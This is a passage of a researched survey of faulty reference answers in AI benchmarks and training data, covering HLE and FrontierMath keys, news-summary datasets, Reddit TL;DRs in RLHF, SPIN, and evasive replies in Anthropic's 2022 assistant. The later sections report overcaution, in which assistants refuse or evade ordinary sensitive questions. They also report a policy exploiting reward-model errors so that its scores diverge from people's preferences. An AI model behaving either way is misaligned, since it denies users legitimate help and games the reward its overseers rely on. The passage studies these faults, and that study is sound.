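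When a model scores 20 to 40%, most of its answers that are marked wrong are in fact wrong. Wrong keys account for a larger share of lost points as models improve, and HLE scores have risen a long way since these tests. If 18% of the keys are wrong and models never match them, a perfect model would score 82%. A model that can correctly answer 90% of the questions would score about 74%, and 18 of the 26 points it lost would be on items with a wrong key. Differences between models would also shrink, because correct answers to those items earn no credit. A model could score above 82% only by matching some of the wrong keys, either because it made the same mistakes or because it saw the key in training.

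Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, found that HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions do not separate the strongest models well. They fitted a statistical model of ability and question difficulty to the answers of 29 language models. The questions measured middling models most precisely, and precision dropped sharply for the best ones. Wrong answer keys could be part of the reason, but the researchers did not test for that.

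### Error rates in other answer keys

Few answer keys seem to be as faulty as HLE's. In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets for classifying images, text and audio. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, used three AI judges to examine 15 sets of Arabic test questions and removed the 5.3% of items that all three flagged. One key gave the number of NATO members as 15, though it is now 32. Another question had three equally plausible options, but the key accepted only one. Requiring all three judges to agree probably reduced false alarms but also missed some errors.

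FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, had a higher error rate than HLE. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, began an AI-assisted review in 2026. In May, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so checking each answer thoroughly takes a lot of expert time even without HLE's five-minute limit.

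A program can also introduce errors into an answer key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules. In one, about US taxes, the program that computed the reference answers did not apply an instruction to enter zero when a certain line was negative, so one taxpayer who owed $703 appeared to be due a refund of $387. Restoring the rule changed 27 of 300 answers (9%) and narrowed the measured gap between two models. These errors are systematic, since they occur only where that line would be negative. Xiao and Cai warn that the faults they selected for close study don't show how common errors are across each benchmark.

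One of those faults comes from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about government policies. The question is who may accompany a worker to a grievance meeting, other than a colleague or her trade union representative. The reference answer lists a family member, an adviser, the colleague and the union representative. Everyone on the list may be allowed to attend under the policy, but the question excluded the last two.

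## News summaries that scored worse than the systems they graded

XSum and CNN/DailyMail, two of the most popular datasets for news summarization, took their reference summaries from text that news websites had published for other purposes. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), human raters scored these references lower than the summaries from most of the systems that researchers were grading against them.

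### Where the summaries came from

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles published from 2010 to 2017. Each article opens with a one-sentence account of what happened, usually written by the article's author. The researchers wanted one-sentence answers to the question "What is the article about?", so they used the opening sentence as the reference and the rest of the article as the text to summarize.

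One of these sentences reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The text left for the model begins "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach". The journalist could write "the incident" because readers had just learned what it was from the opening sentence. Later sentences in this article repeat most of the missing facts, but journalists have no reason to repeat them all, so removing the opening sentence can remove some facts entirely.

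The CNN/DailyMail references began as bullet points that the two websites add to their articles. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), a paper on reading tests for computers, collected about 313,000 articles and turned the bullets into fill-in-the-blank questions by hiding one name at a time. In 2016, *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* put the bullets back in order and treated them as a multi-sentence summary.

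The bullets can be a confusing summary for someone who hasn't read the article. For a Daily Mail article about a £140,000 handbag, they start with a "rare tote" and name its maker, Hermes, only at the end, in a remark about celebrity fans.

### Facts that the article leaves out

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often XSum's references contain material that the rest of the article does not support. They had three trained raters mark the unsupported words in each summary for 500 articles. The raters did not mark paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article.

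In 76.9% of the references, all three raters marked at least one word. Of all the references, 73.1% added something that was not in the article, 7.4% misrepresented something in it, and a few did both. The raters agreed fairly well on individual words, with a kappa of 0.71.

A single unsupported word can put a reference in the 76.9%, even if the word is harmless. One reference mentions the 2016 London mayoral election, but its article never gives the year. The year is correct, and Maynez and colleagues presumed, without checking, that the journalists' other additions were true too. Most of these references are therefore neither wrong nor nonresponsive. But a model given only the rest of the article must already know the missing facts or guess them.

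Models trained on the references also learned to add details that the source articles didn't support. Maynez and colleagues tested four such systems and found unsupported material in 73.1% to 79.3% of their summaries, about the same rate as in the references. But the systems' additions were mostly false, and even for the best system, the raters unanimously confirmed only about a tenth of the unsupported summaries as factual. Another model, which the researchers left out of the ratings, correctly added the year, 2016, when describing the London election, but it also called the Conservative candidate Zac Goldsmith "Zac Goldwin" and gave his party as Labour.

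These models probably learned from the training data that a summary should include details such as a year or a first name, but the data gave them no way to find the correct ones. Their errors also had other causes, since the systems misrepresented facts in the article more than twice as often as the references did.

Maynez and colleagues also used a program that estimates whether an article implies a summary to choose the best of the four systems' summaries for each article. The share of fully supported summaries rose from 26.9%, for the best single system, to 31.5%, but the average score on ROUGE-L, the word-overlap metric, fell from 31.3 to 28.9. Some drop was likely, because three of the four systems had much lower ROUGE scores. Still, a researcher who went by ROUGE alone would have rejected the more faithful summaries.

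Some researchers, including Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) in *Faithful or Extractive?*, avoided the dataset because of the 77% figure. Others use the raters' labels as a test. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, includes 1,250 items in which the model must decide whether an article supports a summary.

### What human raters thought of the references

By 2023, language models could summarize an article from an instruction alone, so researchers could compare them with systems trained to imitate reference summaries. Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models along with Pegasus and BRIO, two older systems trained this way. They tested all ten language models with five example articles and their reference summaries in the prompt, and tested some with only an instruction as well.

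Crowdworkers rated summaries of 100 articles from each dataset, with three people rating each summary. Each person marked whether the summary was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Some of the averages are below, including those for Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

| Summaries | XSum: faithful | XSum: coherent | XSum: relevant | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | CNN/DailyMail: coherent | CNN/DailyMail: relevant |
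|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Pegasus | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| Instruct Davinci, five examples | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 |

On XSum, 12 of the 17 systems beat the references on all three measures, and on CNN/DailyMail, 13 of the 18 did. Most of the others were small models or versions of GPT-3 without instruction training. These totals count a model with examples and the same model without them as two systems.

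The references scored 0.37 because of how the dataset was built, not because of the BBC journalists who wrote them. Each reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the dataset leaves that sentence out of the article text. If the sentence had been kept, every reference would have matched it word for word.

The last row of the table shows that a model can pick up a fault from just a few references. Five XSum examples in the prompt, with no further training, cut Instruct Davinci's faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77. They also raised its coherence from 4.41 to 4.83, so the model seems to have copied the BBC's clear style along with its habit of adding facts. The CNN/DailyMail references are more faithful, and using them as examples barely changed the model's faithfulness. The XSum examples may have been less faithful than usual, because the researchers chose very short articles to fit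 the prompt, and a short text has less room to repeat what the opening sentence reported.

### How a correlation turns negative

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether ROUGE-L ranked the systems in the same order as the raters. They used Kendall's tau, which goes through every pair of systems and compares their order in the two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

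Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. For ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum, tau was −0.27. With 17 systems there are 136 pairs, so ROUGE-L ordered roughly 50 of them the same way as the raters and 86 the opposite way. Random guessing would agree with the raters on about 68. The other four metrics tested also had negative correlations with faithfulness, from −0.08 to −0.23.

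If the references were merely uninformative, the correlation would be around zero. It becomes negative when unfaithful systems score higher against the references than faithful ones, as in the following invented example.

Suppose a dataset's maker cuts the opening sentence, "Fire has damaged a hotel in the centre of Leeds", from a news report and stores it as the reference summary. The rest of the report describes a fire in the hotel's kitchen that brought down a ceiling and mentions that all the guests got out, but it does not name the city.

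A careful system writes "A kitchen fire damaged a hotel but all guests are safe". Four of its words appear in the reference in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.38. A system trained on many such references writes "Fire has damaged a hotel in the centre of Bradford". The city is a wrong guess, but the other nine words match the reference, so the summary scores 0.90.

Suppose every article in the test works like this one. One system never guesses the city, another guesses half the time, and a third always guesses.

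| System | Faithful summaries | ROUGE-L, original reference | ROUGE-L, rewritten reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never guesses | 100% | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Guesses half the time | 50% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Always guesses | 0% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

With the original reference, a system scores higher the more it guesses. The scores rank all three pairs of systems in the opposite order to their faithfulness, so tau is −1. The last column uses a reference written from the remaining text alone: "A kitchen fire damaged a hotel and all the guests escaped". The systems' summaries are the same, but the ranking reverses and tau becomes 1.

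Something similar probably happened on XSum. Pegasus and BRIO, which were trained on the references, were less faithful than every other system except the smallest version of GPT-3. On CNN/DailyMail, Zhang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L scored these two systems above language models that people rated more highly. If ROUGE-L did the same on XSum, that would explain part of the negative correlation.

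ROUGE-L was more useful for qualities on which the references scored well. Where the references scored about 4, ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.72 with relevance on CNN/DailyMail and 0.71 with coherence on XSum. The correlation fell to 0.48 for coherence on CNN/DailyMail, where the references scored 3.20, and to 0.30 for relevance on XSum, where they scored 3.00. ROUGE-L was therefore still a reasonable guide to relevance on CNN/DailyMail, especially between language models, where a lead of more than 0.05 usually meant that people also preferred the higher-scoring model's summaries.

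### Paying for new references

To test whether better references would help, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers after a trial of five articles. The study used 100 articles, 50 from each dataset, and three writers summarized each one in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Writers earned $4 per summary and spent 12 to 15 minutes on each.

Raters scored the writers' summaries 0.93 for faithfulness, compared with about 0.6 for the original references across the two datasets. When Zhang and colleagues used the new summaries as references for XSum, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness became positive, though this test covered only 50 articles. The new summaries also had an advantage over the old references, because the writers worked from the BBC articles with the opening sentence restored. Restoring that sentence is arguably part of the fix, since removing it caused much of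 the problem.

Six people compared the writers' summaries with Instruct Davinci's without knowing which was which, and preferred each about equally often. But they agreed on which was better barely more often than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). Each rater had steady preferences that differed from the others', so the even split mostly reflects differences in taste. One of the writers, who was also a rater, preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though they copied far more from the article than the writer's own did.

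Copying may also account for some of Instruct Davinci's faithfulness score of 0.97, which makes the writers' 0.93 more impressive. About 92% of the words in the model's summaries came from the article, compared with 81% for the writers, and the model copied much longer passages. Ladhak and colleagues had shown that copying can raise faithfulness by training one model separately on each of four groups of news headlines, sorted by how much they copied. The version trained on the group with the least copying was faithful 72% of the time, and the one trained on the group with the most was faithful 89% of the time.

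Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) judged human summaries more harshly in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. They collected 50 items newer than the models' training data for each of five tasks, and raters preferred the language models' summaries to the human references in every task. In summaries that combined several news articles, the raters found 62 unsupported sentences in the references and 5 in GPT-4's summaries. For single news articles, the counts were 13 and 8.

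But Pu and colleagues built their news sets from the same kinds of sources and by the same methods as the older datasets, so these comparisons also involve text written for another purpose. The gap is smaller when people write summaries for the task. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students rated human and model summaries of 48 texts from 12 genres. The human summarizers had followed written guidelines, and their summaries averaged 4.48 out of 5 for consistency with the text, the same as Claude 3.5's and within the range of the other three models.

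As with ELI5, good references alone don't make ROUGE reliable. *References Matter* tested this partly on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with ten extra human summaries. The researchers picked one reference per article at random, ranked the systems by ROUGE, and repeated this 100 times. The rankings agreed only weakly or moderately, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Metrics that compare meaning were more stable. Even so, 79% of the recent summarization papers the researchers surveyed used ROUGE.

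### References written by language models

Rewriting the 11,334 references in XSum's test set at $4 each would cost about $45,000, and rewriting the training set would cost over $800,000. A language model can write hundreds of summaries in a few hours, so *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen1.5-72B and Llama2-70B to write new references.

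They first tested these references on the summaries and human ratings from Zhang and colleagues' study. The table gives ROUGE-L's correlation with the ratings.

| References | XSum relevance | XSum coherence | CNN/DailyMail relevance | CNN/DailyMail coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Written by Qwen | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Written by Llama | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

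The correlation with relevance on XSum rose the most, because the original references there were poor. The correlation with coherence on XSum fell, perhaps because the BBC's sentences were good examples of clear writing. Xu, Chen and colleagues don't give a correlation with faithfulness, which they assessed separately with a program that compares each summary with its article rather than with a reference.

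This method may favor models from the same family as the one that wrote the references, since related models tend to write alike. *References Matter* raises a similar concern, noting that language models' summaries vary less than people's and have patterns of their own. Xu, Chen and colleagues tried to limit the problem by averaging the scores from the two sets of references. But their test included smaller models from both the Qwen and Llama families, so averaging could reduce any advantage for them without removing it.

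In these results, models seem to gain little when a related model writes the references. Two Llama 3.2 models without instruction training gained an average of about 0.2 points out of 100 on BERTScore, a metric that compares meaning, when the references came from Llama instead of Qwen. InternLM2, an unrelated model, gained about 0.7. This is weak evidence, because Llama 3.2 is a later generation than the model that wrote the references, and a model trained directly on the reference writer's output could gain much more.

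The correlations may also have improved partly because the top-rated systems wrote in the same style as the new references. The models that people rated most highly in Zhang and colleagues' study had been trained to follow instructions, as had the two models that wrote those references. If the shared style did raise the correlations, ROUGE-L might score a good summarizer with a different style too low.

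### Revising references in hospital records

Hospital records have the same problem as XSum. When a patient goes home, a doctor writes an account of the stay, and researchers use it as a reference summary of the notes made before discharge. But the doctor may remember things that aren't in those notes.

*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) compared about a million sentences from summaries of hospital stays with the patients' medical notes. It counted a sentence as supported if a program found all its medical terms in the notes and its meaning was close enough to that of the relevant passages. By this test, 59% of the sentences were unsupported. The test can reject supported sentences, and about 15% of those it rejected had no missing medical terms.

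Discarding every account with unsupported material would have left too little training data, so the researchers trained a model to rewrite the unsupported sentences. They had another model corrupt sentences that the notes did support, for instance by substituting different drugs or diagnoses. The rewriting model learned to recover the original sentence from the corrupted one and the relevant notes. The researchers then applied it to the sentences that had failed the test.

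In one of those sentences, a patient with a frequent cough had received Robitussin and codeine. The notes mentioned the cough but neither drug, so the model removed the drugs from the sentence and added that she was on BiPAP, a breathing aid that the notes did mention.

The researchers then trained summarization models on different versions of the references. With the original references, 36.8% of the medical terms in the model's summaries had no support in the notes. Training only on the better-supported references reduced this to 18.4%, and training on rewritten references reduced it to between 3.8% and 5.6%, depending on how closely the rewriting kept to the notes. Summaries from models trained on rewritten references also covered more of the supported terms in the doctors' accounts.

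These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the same kind of term matching was used to choose which sentences to rewrite and to grade the results. A clinician who rated summaries of ten cases found a smaller difference between filtering and rewriting. On a scale of 1 to 5, consistency with the notes averaged 1.5 with the original references, 3.2 with the filtered ones and 3.5 with the rewritten ones. Coherence fell from 3.5 with the original references to 2.7 with the rewritten ones, possibly because the model revised each sentence without considering the rest of the account.

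Rewriting also removes true information. If the patient did receive codeine, her next doctor may need to know, so it would be better to find the missing medication record and add it to the notes.

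## Reddit summaries and a reward model that surpassed its references

A developer can ask people whether a model's output is better than a bad reference instead of rewriting the reference. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2020 with TL;DRs ("too long; didn't read"), the short summaries Reddit users add to their own long posts. They trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries, then used it to train a policy whose summaries people preferred to the posters' own.

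### Where the references enter

The original dataset had about three million posts. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, very long posts and forums that outsiders would struggle to follow, which left 287,790. They then discarded reference summaries that began with words like "Edit" or "Update", contained too much profanity, or fell outside 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 123,169 posts, or 43%, remained. The length limits allowed fairer comparisons, but they also removed bad references. Summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor, and the reward model later scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 lower on average.

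The researchers next trained language models to reproduce the remaining references. These supervised models served as baselines and as starting points for the reward model and the policy. The penalty for drifting also kept the policy close to its starting point, so the references still influenced its writing.

Labelers also compared references with other summaries, in about 28,200 (44%) of the 64,700 pairs used for the final reward models. The researchers then set the references' average score to zero, and in the main test they had people compare each model's summaries with the references.

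The reinforcement learning itself needed only posts. Stiennon and colleagues could therefore use all 287,790, including those whose summaries they had thrown out.

### How far the models surpassed the references

Rearranged, the Bradley-Terry formula turns p, the rate at which people prefer a model's summary to the reference, into a gap in reward:

reward gap = log(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.61, the gap is log(0.61/0.39), or 0.45.

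| Model | Preferred to the reference | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, about 13 billion parameters | 43% | −0.28 |
| Human-feedback model, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% | 0.45 |
| Human-feedback model, 6.7 billion parameters, adjusted for length | about 65% | 0.62 |

Without the adjustment for length, the last figure would be about 70%. The feedback models wrote longer summaries than the posters, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from the two systems being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. They then used it to estimate the preference rate for summaries of equal length.

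Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave full marks to 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries, 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from a supervised model of the same size.

The reward gaps are approximate because they come from people's votes, not from the reward model's own scores, and the formula does not always predict votes well. It implies, for example, that the smaller feedback model would beat the supervised one 67% of the time. But *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that votes between closely related chatbots are more one-sided than the formula predicts. Between versions of the same model, when the formula predicted a 70% win rate, the actual rate was about 76%. If the same holds for summaries, the 67% is too low.

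One post shows how a reference can mislead someone who reads only the summary. A 20-year-old was about to go on his first date, a bike ride to the beach. He had once had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. His TL;DR begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which a stranger could take to mean he had just come out of one. The larger feedback model's summary includes "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach" and a request for tips.

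People can write much better summaries than the posters' TL;DRs. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, paid experienced annotators to summarize posts from the same dataset in at most 48 tokens. Raters preferred the annotators' summaries to the posters' 72% of the time, a gap of 0.94 in log-odds. A model that beats the TL;DRs may therefore still write worse summaries than a careful person.

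OpenAI's labelers also rated the CNN/DailyMail references, which are bullet points from news websites, below the first three sentences of the article. The references averaged 5.54 out of 7, and the three sentences averaged 6.23. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length lowered their score to 5.68, still slightly above the references.

The researchers examined 143 of these comparisons. In 20, the labeler had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article. The bullets' writers often assumed that readers had seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. The labeler preferred the reference by a similar margin in only 7 cases.

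### Why comparison can escape a bad reference

A supervised model learns to imitate the references by minimizing

loss = −log π(reference | post)

where π is the probability the model assigns to the reference. The only way to reduce this loss is to make the reference more probable, however bad it is. Stiennon and colleagues add that the loss makes no distinction between important errors, such as invented facts, and trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym.

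In a comparison, the labeler can reject the reference. If labelers regularly reject TL;DRs that would confuse an outsider, the reward model learns to give such summaries low scores, and the policy gets a higher reward for writing clearer ones. Reference quality has no direct effect on the 56% of pairs that don't include a reference.

A model trained to imitate references can still write better summaries than the average reference. Labelers gave the CNN/DailyMail references a score of 5.54 and gave 5.92 to the summaries of T5, a model trained on them. A model that searches for the most probable summary can avoid mistakes that vary from one reference to the next, but it is more likely to repeat mistakes that many references share, such as the unsupported details in XSum.

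Training a model on comparisons can push it beyond both responses in a pair. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed this with a small Llama model that used an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. When they trained it to imitate responses with three headings, it used 4.4. When they trained it to prefer three headings to two, it used 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The pairs taught it that more headings were better but set no upper limit.

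For the second test they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They also tried both methods on ordinary answers from models weaker than the one they were training. Imitating the better answer in each pair lowered the model's average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while learning to prefer it to the worse answer raised the score to 64.5.

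OpenAI's results do not isolate the effect of comparison, because the feedback models also benefited from thousands of hours of labelers' work. Stiennon and colleagues were unable to put the same effort into writing better references for the supervised models. Scheurer and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 5,000 of their annotators' summaries, but its output beat the annotators' own work only 28.9% of the time. Using a reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries worked better. That method started from a different version of GPT-3 and needed much more computation per summary, so this study does not isolate the effect of comparison either. But it suggests that better references alone would not have made the supervised models as good as the feedback models.

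ROUGE became less useful as the models improved. It agreed with OpenAI's labelers on about 57% of pairs written by supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the larger feedback model, which is no better than chance. The larger reward model still agreed with the labelers on 62% of the feedback model's pairs.

### What comparison does not escape

Labelers judged how well a summary would inform someone who could not see the post. Reddit users wrote their TL;DRs for people who could scroll up and read it, so the TL;DRs may have served those readers better than the scores suggest.

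Labelers given the same instructions still disagreed about what mattered most. One post was about a woman who feared she would cry while shopping for a wedding dress and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary described that fear accurately but left out most of the rest of the post. The other also covered her trouble with the bridal party, but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one.

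On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so many pairs evidently had no clear winner. Across the reward model's training data, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77% on pairs with enough votes, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Leaving out the less reliable labelers did not make the reward model more accurate.

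Labelers also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the reward model exaggerated this preference. The researchers tested it on summaries that people had edited to improve them. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, about as often as people preferred it. When the edit made a summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 66% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

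Another bias, toward summaries that ask for advice, probably came from the choice of posts. About two-thirds were about relationships, and many of the writers wanted advice. The researchers took reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher 66% of the time, and the larger one only about 25% of the time.

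A policy can also exploit a reward model's errors. The researchers used an earlier reward model to train a series of policies, each with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### When the human answer wins by default

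Some methods build preference pairs without human judgments by labeling the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. This rule is wrong more often as the model improves. On the Reddit data, it would have matched people's choices 57% of the time when the rejected answer came from the supervised model, but only 39% when it came from the smaller feedback model.

A well-known example is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The current model answers each question in the dataset, and a new version then learns to favor the stored answer over that one. For any answer a, let

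g(a) = log(new model's probability of a / old model's probability of a)

Training minimizes

loss = log(1 + e^(−λ[g(stored answer) − g(model's answer)]))

where λ is a setting that controls how far the model moves in each round. The new model then writes the next set of losing answers, and the process repeats. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it settles only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. They acknowledge that this puts a ceiling on performance.

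SPIN raised a model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. Chen and colleagues describe the stored answers as human, but the answers came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models. Those models were probably stronger than the one in training, so the default label, which prefers the stored answer, may often have been right.

One example from Chen and colleagues is a question about which form of transport is most popular with commuters in Southampton. The original model answered that 55% used cars and gave percentages for three alternatives. The stored answer begins "I don't have access to current data", then names buses. After one round of SPIN, the model began with a similar disclaimer, named public transport in general, and added that people also cycle, walk, drive and take taxis. Chen and colleagues count this as progress because the percentages may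 have been invented. But the new reply is vaguer than the original, and SPIN has no step for checking whether cars or buses is the correct answer.

The effect is clearer with the question about returning a kettle. Suppose 60% of the stored replies to such questions are "any of our shops" and 40% are "thirty days". The model starts out better than its data and names the shops only 10% of the time. If λ is 2 and each round of training reaches its optimum, Chen and colleagues' theory gives

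new odds of naming the shops = √(old odds × odds in the dataset)

The old odds are 1/9 and the dataset's are 3/2, so the new odds are about 0.41, and the model names the shops 29% of the time. The next two rounds raise this to 44% and 52%, and further rounds bring it closer to 60%. Customers would presumably have chosen "thirty days" nearly every time, but SPIN doesn't use their preferences.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO essentially reduces to imitating the chosen answers when those answers are fixed and the rejected ones come from the model as it trains. Geng and colleagues' gains came from pairs in which the chosen answer was usually better. When they instead used a weaker model's answers as the chosen ones and the trained model's own as the rejected ones, the trained model's average score fell from 63.9 to 63.2.

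Later versions of SPIN still assume that the stored answers are better than the model's. *SPACE* (2025) reports that SPIN can lower the reward of the stored answers, because it only has to widen the gap between them and the model's answers, and treats this as a defect to correct. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) makes the training more stable but still favors the stored answer.

Other researchers train a second model to recognize the human answers, then reward the policy when its own answers pass as human. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) does this with expert answers. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the policy's only reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that its answer came from the reference set. These methods help where no program can check an answer, but a policy could earn reward by copying a common fault in the references.

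An answer can also seem more human without being better. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu with AI answers edited to remove excessive explanation. Raters preferred the AI answers 67.4% of the time, even though they more often judged the real ones to be human-written. A default label favoring the human answer would have contradicted the raters in about two-thirds of these comparisons.

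Some recent methods rely less on whether a person or a model wrote an answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labeling every expert answer good and every model answer bad mainly teaches differences in style. Its method counts a model's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's answer, though this would still mislabel reasoning when the expert is wrong. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines human demonstrations with a program that checks answers, so resembling a person is only part of the goal.

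A developer can also have a judge compare each new response with a fixed reference. The response can then be judged better than the reference, but a weak reference soon stops being useful. In *Writing-RL* (2025), models trained against low-quality references quickly learned to beat them and then stopped improving.

The default can cause trouble even when the human answer is of the right kind. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes teaching a small chatbot to refuse unsafe requests. The researchers first paired the chatbot's own replies with human-written refusals, which served as the chosen answers. This made the chatbot refuse too often and lose some of its earlier abilities. It would have been unlikely to word refusals as the humans did, so learning them required large changes. When the researchers had the chatbot write the refusals itself, it learned to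 refuse unsafe requests without these side effects.

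## Evasive replies that were rewarded as harmless

A chatbot can learn to refuse too often even if nobody writes refusals for it to copy. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant on people's choices between pairs of replies, and it began to respond to sensitive questions with replies such as "I can't answer that". They concluded that their preference data had probably taught the reward model to favor such replies.

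### Two sets of comparisons

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a language model that offered two replies at every turn. In one set of conversations, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful statements and chose the more harmful reply, which then counted as the worse of the pair. The workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and trained reward models on a mixture of the two.

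A canned refusal is hard to beat on harmlessness because it contains nothing harmful. One test question asks why prisons are full of Black and Brown people. A real answer has to discuss race, crime and the courts, and some raters will object to part of it. They will find nothing to object to in "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content." The dataset also contains mistakes, but a worker can follow the instruction perfectly and still favor the reply that doesn't answer.

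Even a slight tilt in the labels can have a large effect. Suppose 60% of raters find the real answer more harmful than the refusal. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the refusal a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy that earns the most reward has

new odds of refusing = old odds × e^(lead/λ)

With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, the odds of refusing rise 58-fold, so a policy that refused 5% of the time would end up refusing 75%. Bai, Jones and colleagues set λ at 0.001, so low that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The optimal policy at that value would refuse practically every time, though real training stops well short of the optimum.

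Bai, Jones and colleagues point out that refusing is also easy to learn, because the policy only has to recognize that a request might be harmful. They would have preferred a model that explains what is wrong with the request and perhaps talks the person out of it, which they call a "hostage negotiator". But each conversation in the data continued from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn the policy never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looked like.

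### What the developers measured

To see how far the two goals conflict, the researchers trained some reward models on only one set of comparisons and tested them on the other. These models did significantly worse than chance. A reward model trained only on harmlessness tended to score the less helpful reply to an ordinary request higher. This is consistent with the model having learned that "declining is good", but it doesn't prove that the preferred replies were evasive, because the test didn't count refusals separately.

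Reward models trained on the mixture did well on both sets, especially the larger models. The researchers suggest that these models may first classify a prompt by which set it resembles, then score the reply to match. If so, a harmless question about a sensitive subject could cause problems because it resembles an attempt to provoke the model.

Early policies in the project gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Compared with the scores in the reward model's training data, one policy's harmlessness score was near the top of the range, while its helpfulness score was ordinary. The researchers inferred that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, and partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts.

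The fix was incomplete. When asked who the most beautiful person was, a later model replied that it was just an AI with no opinion on such matters. It also said it had no opinion on whether two men should be allowed to marry, before explaining US law and giving polling figures.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), by many of the same researchers, reports that the assistant often refused controversial questions, and that one objectionable request could leave it evasive for the rest of the conversation. The introduction states without hedging that this happened because crowdworkers rewarded evasiveness. The detailed discussion is more cautious, saying that the instructions "likely" produced data favoring evasive replies and that this data "likely" caused the reward models to favor them too. Nobody reports counting the evasive replies among the preferred ones, so this explanation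 remains a plausible inference.

### A new instruction for the raters

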